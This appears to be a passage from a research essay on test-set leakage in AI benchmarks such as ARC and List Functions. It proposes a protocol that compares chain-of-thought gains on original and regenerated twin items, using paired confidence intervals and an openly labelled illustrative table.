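GSM-Symbolic supplies new school maths problems, and ARC-TGI does the same for grid puzzles on a larger scale. Nishat and colleagues describe its 461 human-checked programs. One part of a program draws a valid input grid, another applies the rule, and a third assembles the demonstrations and rejects ambiguous sets. In one family of puzzles, the solver must join separate coloured bars into a stack. The number, length and colour of the bars vary from grid to grid, but the direction in which they join stays the same within a puzzle.

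New grids prevent item leakage, but the model may still have seen the same tasks in training, because the original puzzles and the programs are public. Testing for transfer to new rules requires programs that the model never trained on, and outsiders can't check a commercial model's training data.

Invented vocabulary goes further, but MiniSCAN's words are public, so an evaluator would have to draw new ones for each test. *MATHEMAGIC* similarly alters the rules of arithmetic. A model may still know the operations behind the new words, and probably no test that people can solve would remove that kind of familiarity.

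The ARC Prize Foundation relies on secrecy for its official scores. But it tests commercial models on its semi-private puzzles through the developers' own services, so each test sends the puzzles to the developers. The developers could then train on them, as Li and Flanigan suspected OpenAI had done with researchers' queries. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn, because only the foundation can run the same puzzles with and without reasoning.

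Test items written after a model's training cutoff don't need to be kept secret. New competition problems appear every year, and O'Brien and colleagues mention AntiLeakBench, which builds questions from facts that changed after the cutoff. Zawalski and colleagues found that the median CoDeC scores of six models were 5 to 15 points higher on competition years before the cutoff than on later ones, so the date matters. This protection lasts only until developers train the next model. New competition problems also resemble old ones, and a question about a recent fact tests knowledge rather than the ability to learn a rule.

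### A protocol for measuring the CoT gain

Running the same comparison on original and regenerated items comes close to separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of leakage, though no single design does so completely. List Functions suits this well because a short program can apply each rule to new lists.

The evaluator first writes a twin for each original item, with the same rule, the same number of demonstrations and lists of similar length. For "keep the elements after the first 0", one new demonstration might turn [64, 0, 12, 0, 77] into [12, 0, 77], which rules out "after the last 0". Another might turn [35, 90, 8, 0, 51] into [51], which rules out "after the first single-digit number". Twins that exclude more wrong rules than the originals are easier, so the evaluator should make the demonstrations about equally informative in both versions. A third version with new rules,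 made by joining two list operations at random, allows a rough check on task exposure.

Each model then answers every item both directly and with CoT, under the same settings. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would also measure differences in their training. The evaluator should force the model to answer directly, as Ariel and colleagues did. For models that no longer allow this, the best available baseline is the lowest reasoning setting, and the result compares more reasoning with less.

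The token limit for direct answers should fit the longest correct output. Sixteen tokens are enough for a number but too few for many lists or a grid with 900 cells. The evaluator should also check that direct replies contain only the answer. The CoT limit should be high enough that few rationales reach it. The results should include the share that do, along with the share of replies in each condition that the scoring script couldn't read.

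The evaluator should test several wordings of each prompt, because a change of wording can shift the result by as much as the effect under study. Across four wordings, the scores of most models in *MATHEMAGIC* had a standard deviation of less than 5 points, but for Llama3 8B it was between 9 and 14. By comparison, CoT lowered scores on the nine benchmarks by about 5 points on average. The evaluator should choose the wordings before seeing the test results and report the average and range of the scores, since picking the best wording for one condition would favour that condition.

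Because both conditions use the same items, the interval for the gain should be a paired one. Let b be the share of items that only CoT gets right and d the share that only direct answering gets right. The gain is b − d, and its standard error with n items is

√((b + d − (b − d)²) / n).

The table works through made-up results for 1,250 original items and 1,250 twins.

| Version | Only CoT right (%) | Only direct right (%) | CoT gain (points) | 95% interval |
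|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 10 | 15 | −5.0 | −7.8 to −2.2 |
| New items, same rules | 12 | 13 | −1.0 | −3.8 to 1.8 |
| Difference (original minus new) | | | −4.0 | −7.9 to −0.1 |

The last row estimates how much item leakage changes the measured gain from CoT. Here, CoT seems to lower the score by 5 points on the published benchmark but by only 1 point on fresh items, so leaked answers would account for about 4 points of the loss. A positive difference would mean that leakage had made CoT look better than it is, which is the effect leaked solutions would have. Lan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K give a real estimate of this kind, a difference of −10.7 points between reworded training questions and versions with new numbers.

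The interval in the example only just excludes zero, even with 1,250 items. Because the number of original items is fixed, even an unlimited supply of twins would shrink the margin only from 3.9 points to 2.8. Comparing each item with its own twin may narrow it further. On MiniARC, which has 149 puzzles, the margin for a single gain would be about 8 points at these rates, so a leakage effect of 4 points would be undetectable. If several items share a rule, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the evaluator should compute the interval by resampling whole rules.

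The difference also includes any gap in difficulty between the two versions. A model that can't have seen the originals serves as a control. If its gain differs by 3 points between the versions, only about 1 of the 4 points can be attributed to leakage. Such a model is easy to find for SALT, which came out in 2025, but hard to find for List Functions, because models from before 2020 could barely do the task. An open model with a searchable training corpus is the next best choice.

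The procedure should be run on several sizes from one family, such as the three Llama 3.1 models. Larger models memorise more text, so leakage may distort their gains more. But the falling CoDeC scores in the Qwen2.5 family suggest that larger models may also depend less on memorised text. Estimating the difference at each size would test both possibilities and show whether a small model's apparent trouble with CoT persists on items that no model has seen.

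The gain on the new rules is harder to interpret. If it differs from the gain on the twins, the cause could be task exposure, but it could also be difficulty, because rules that join two operations are harder to infer and take longer to carry out. The evaluator can reduce the difference in difficulty by matching the two sets on direct accuracy in a model with a known training corpus. Even then, the new rules consist of familiar list operations, so the comparison estimates the effect of having seen a rule but not of having seen its steps.
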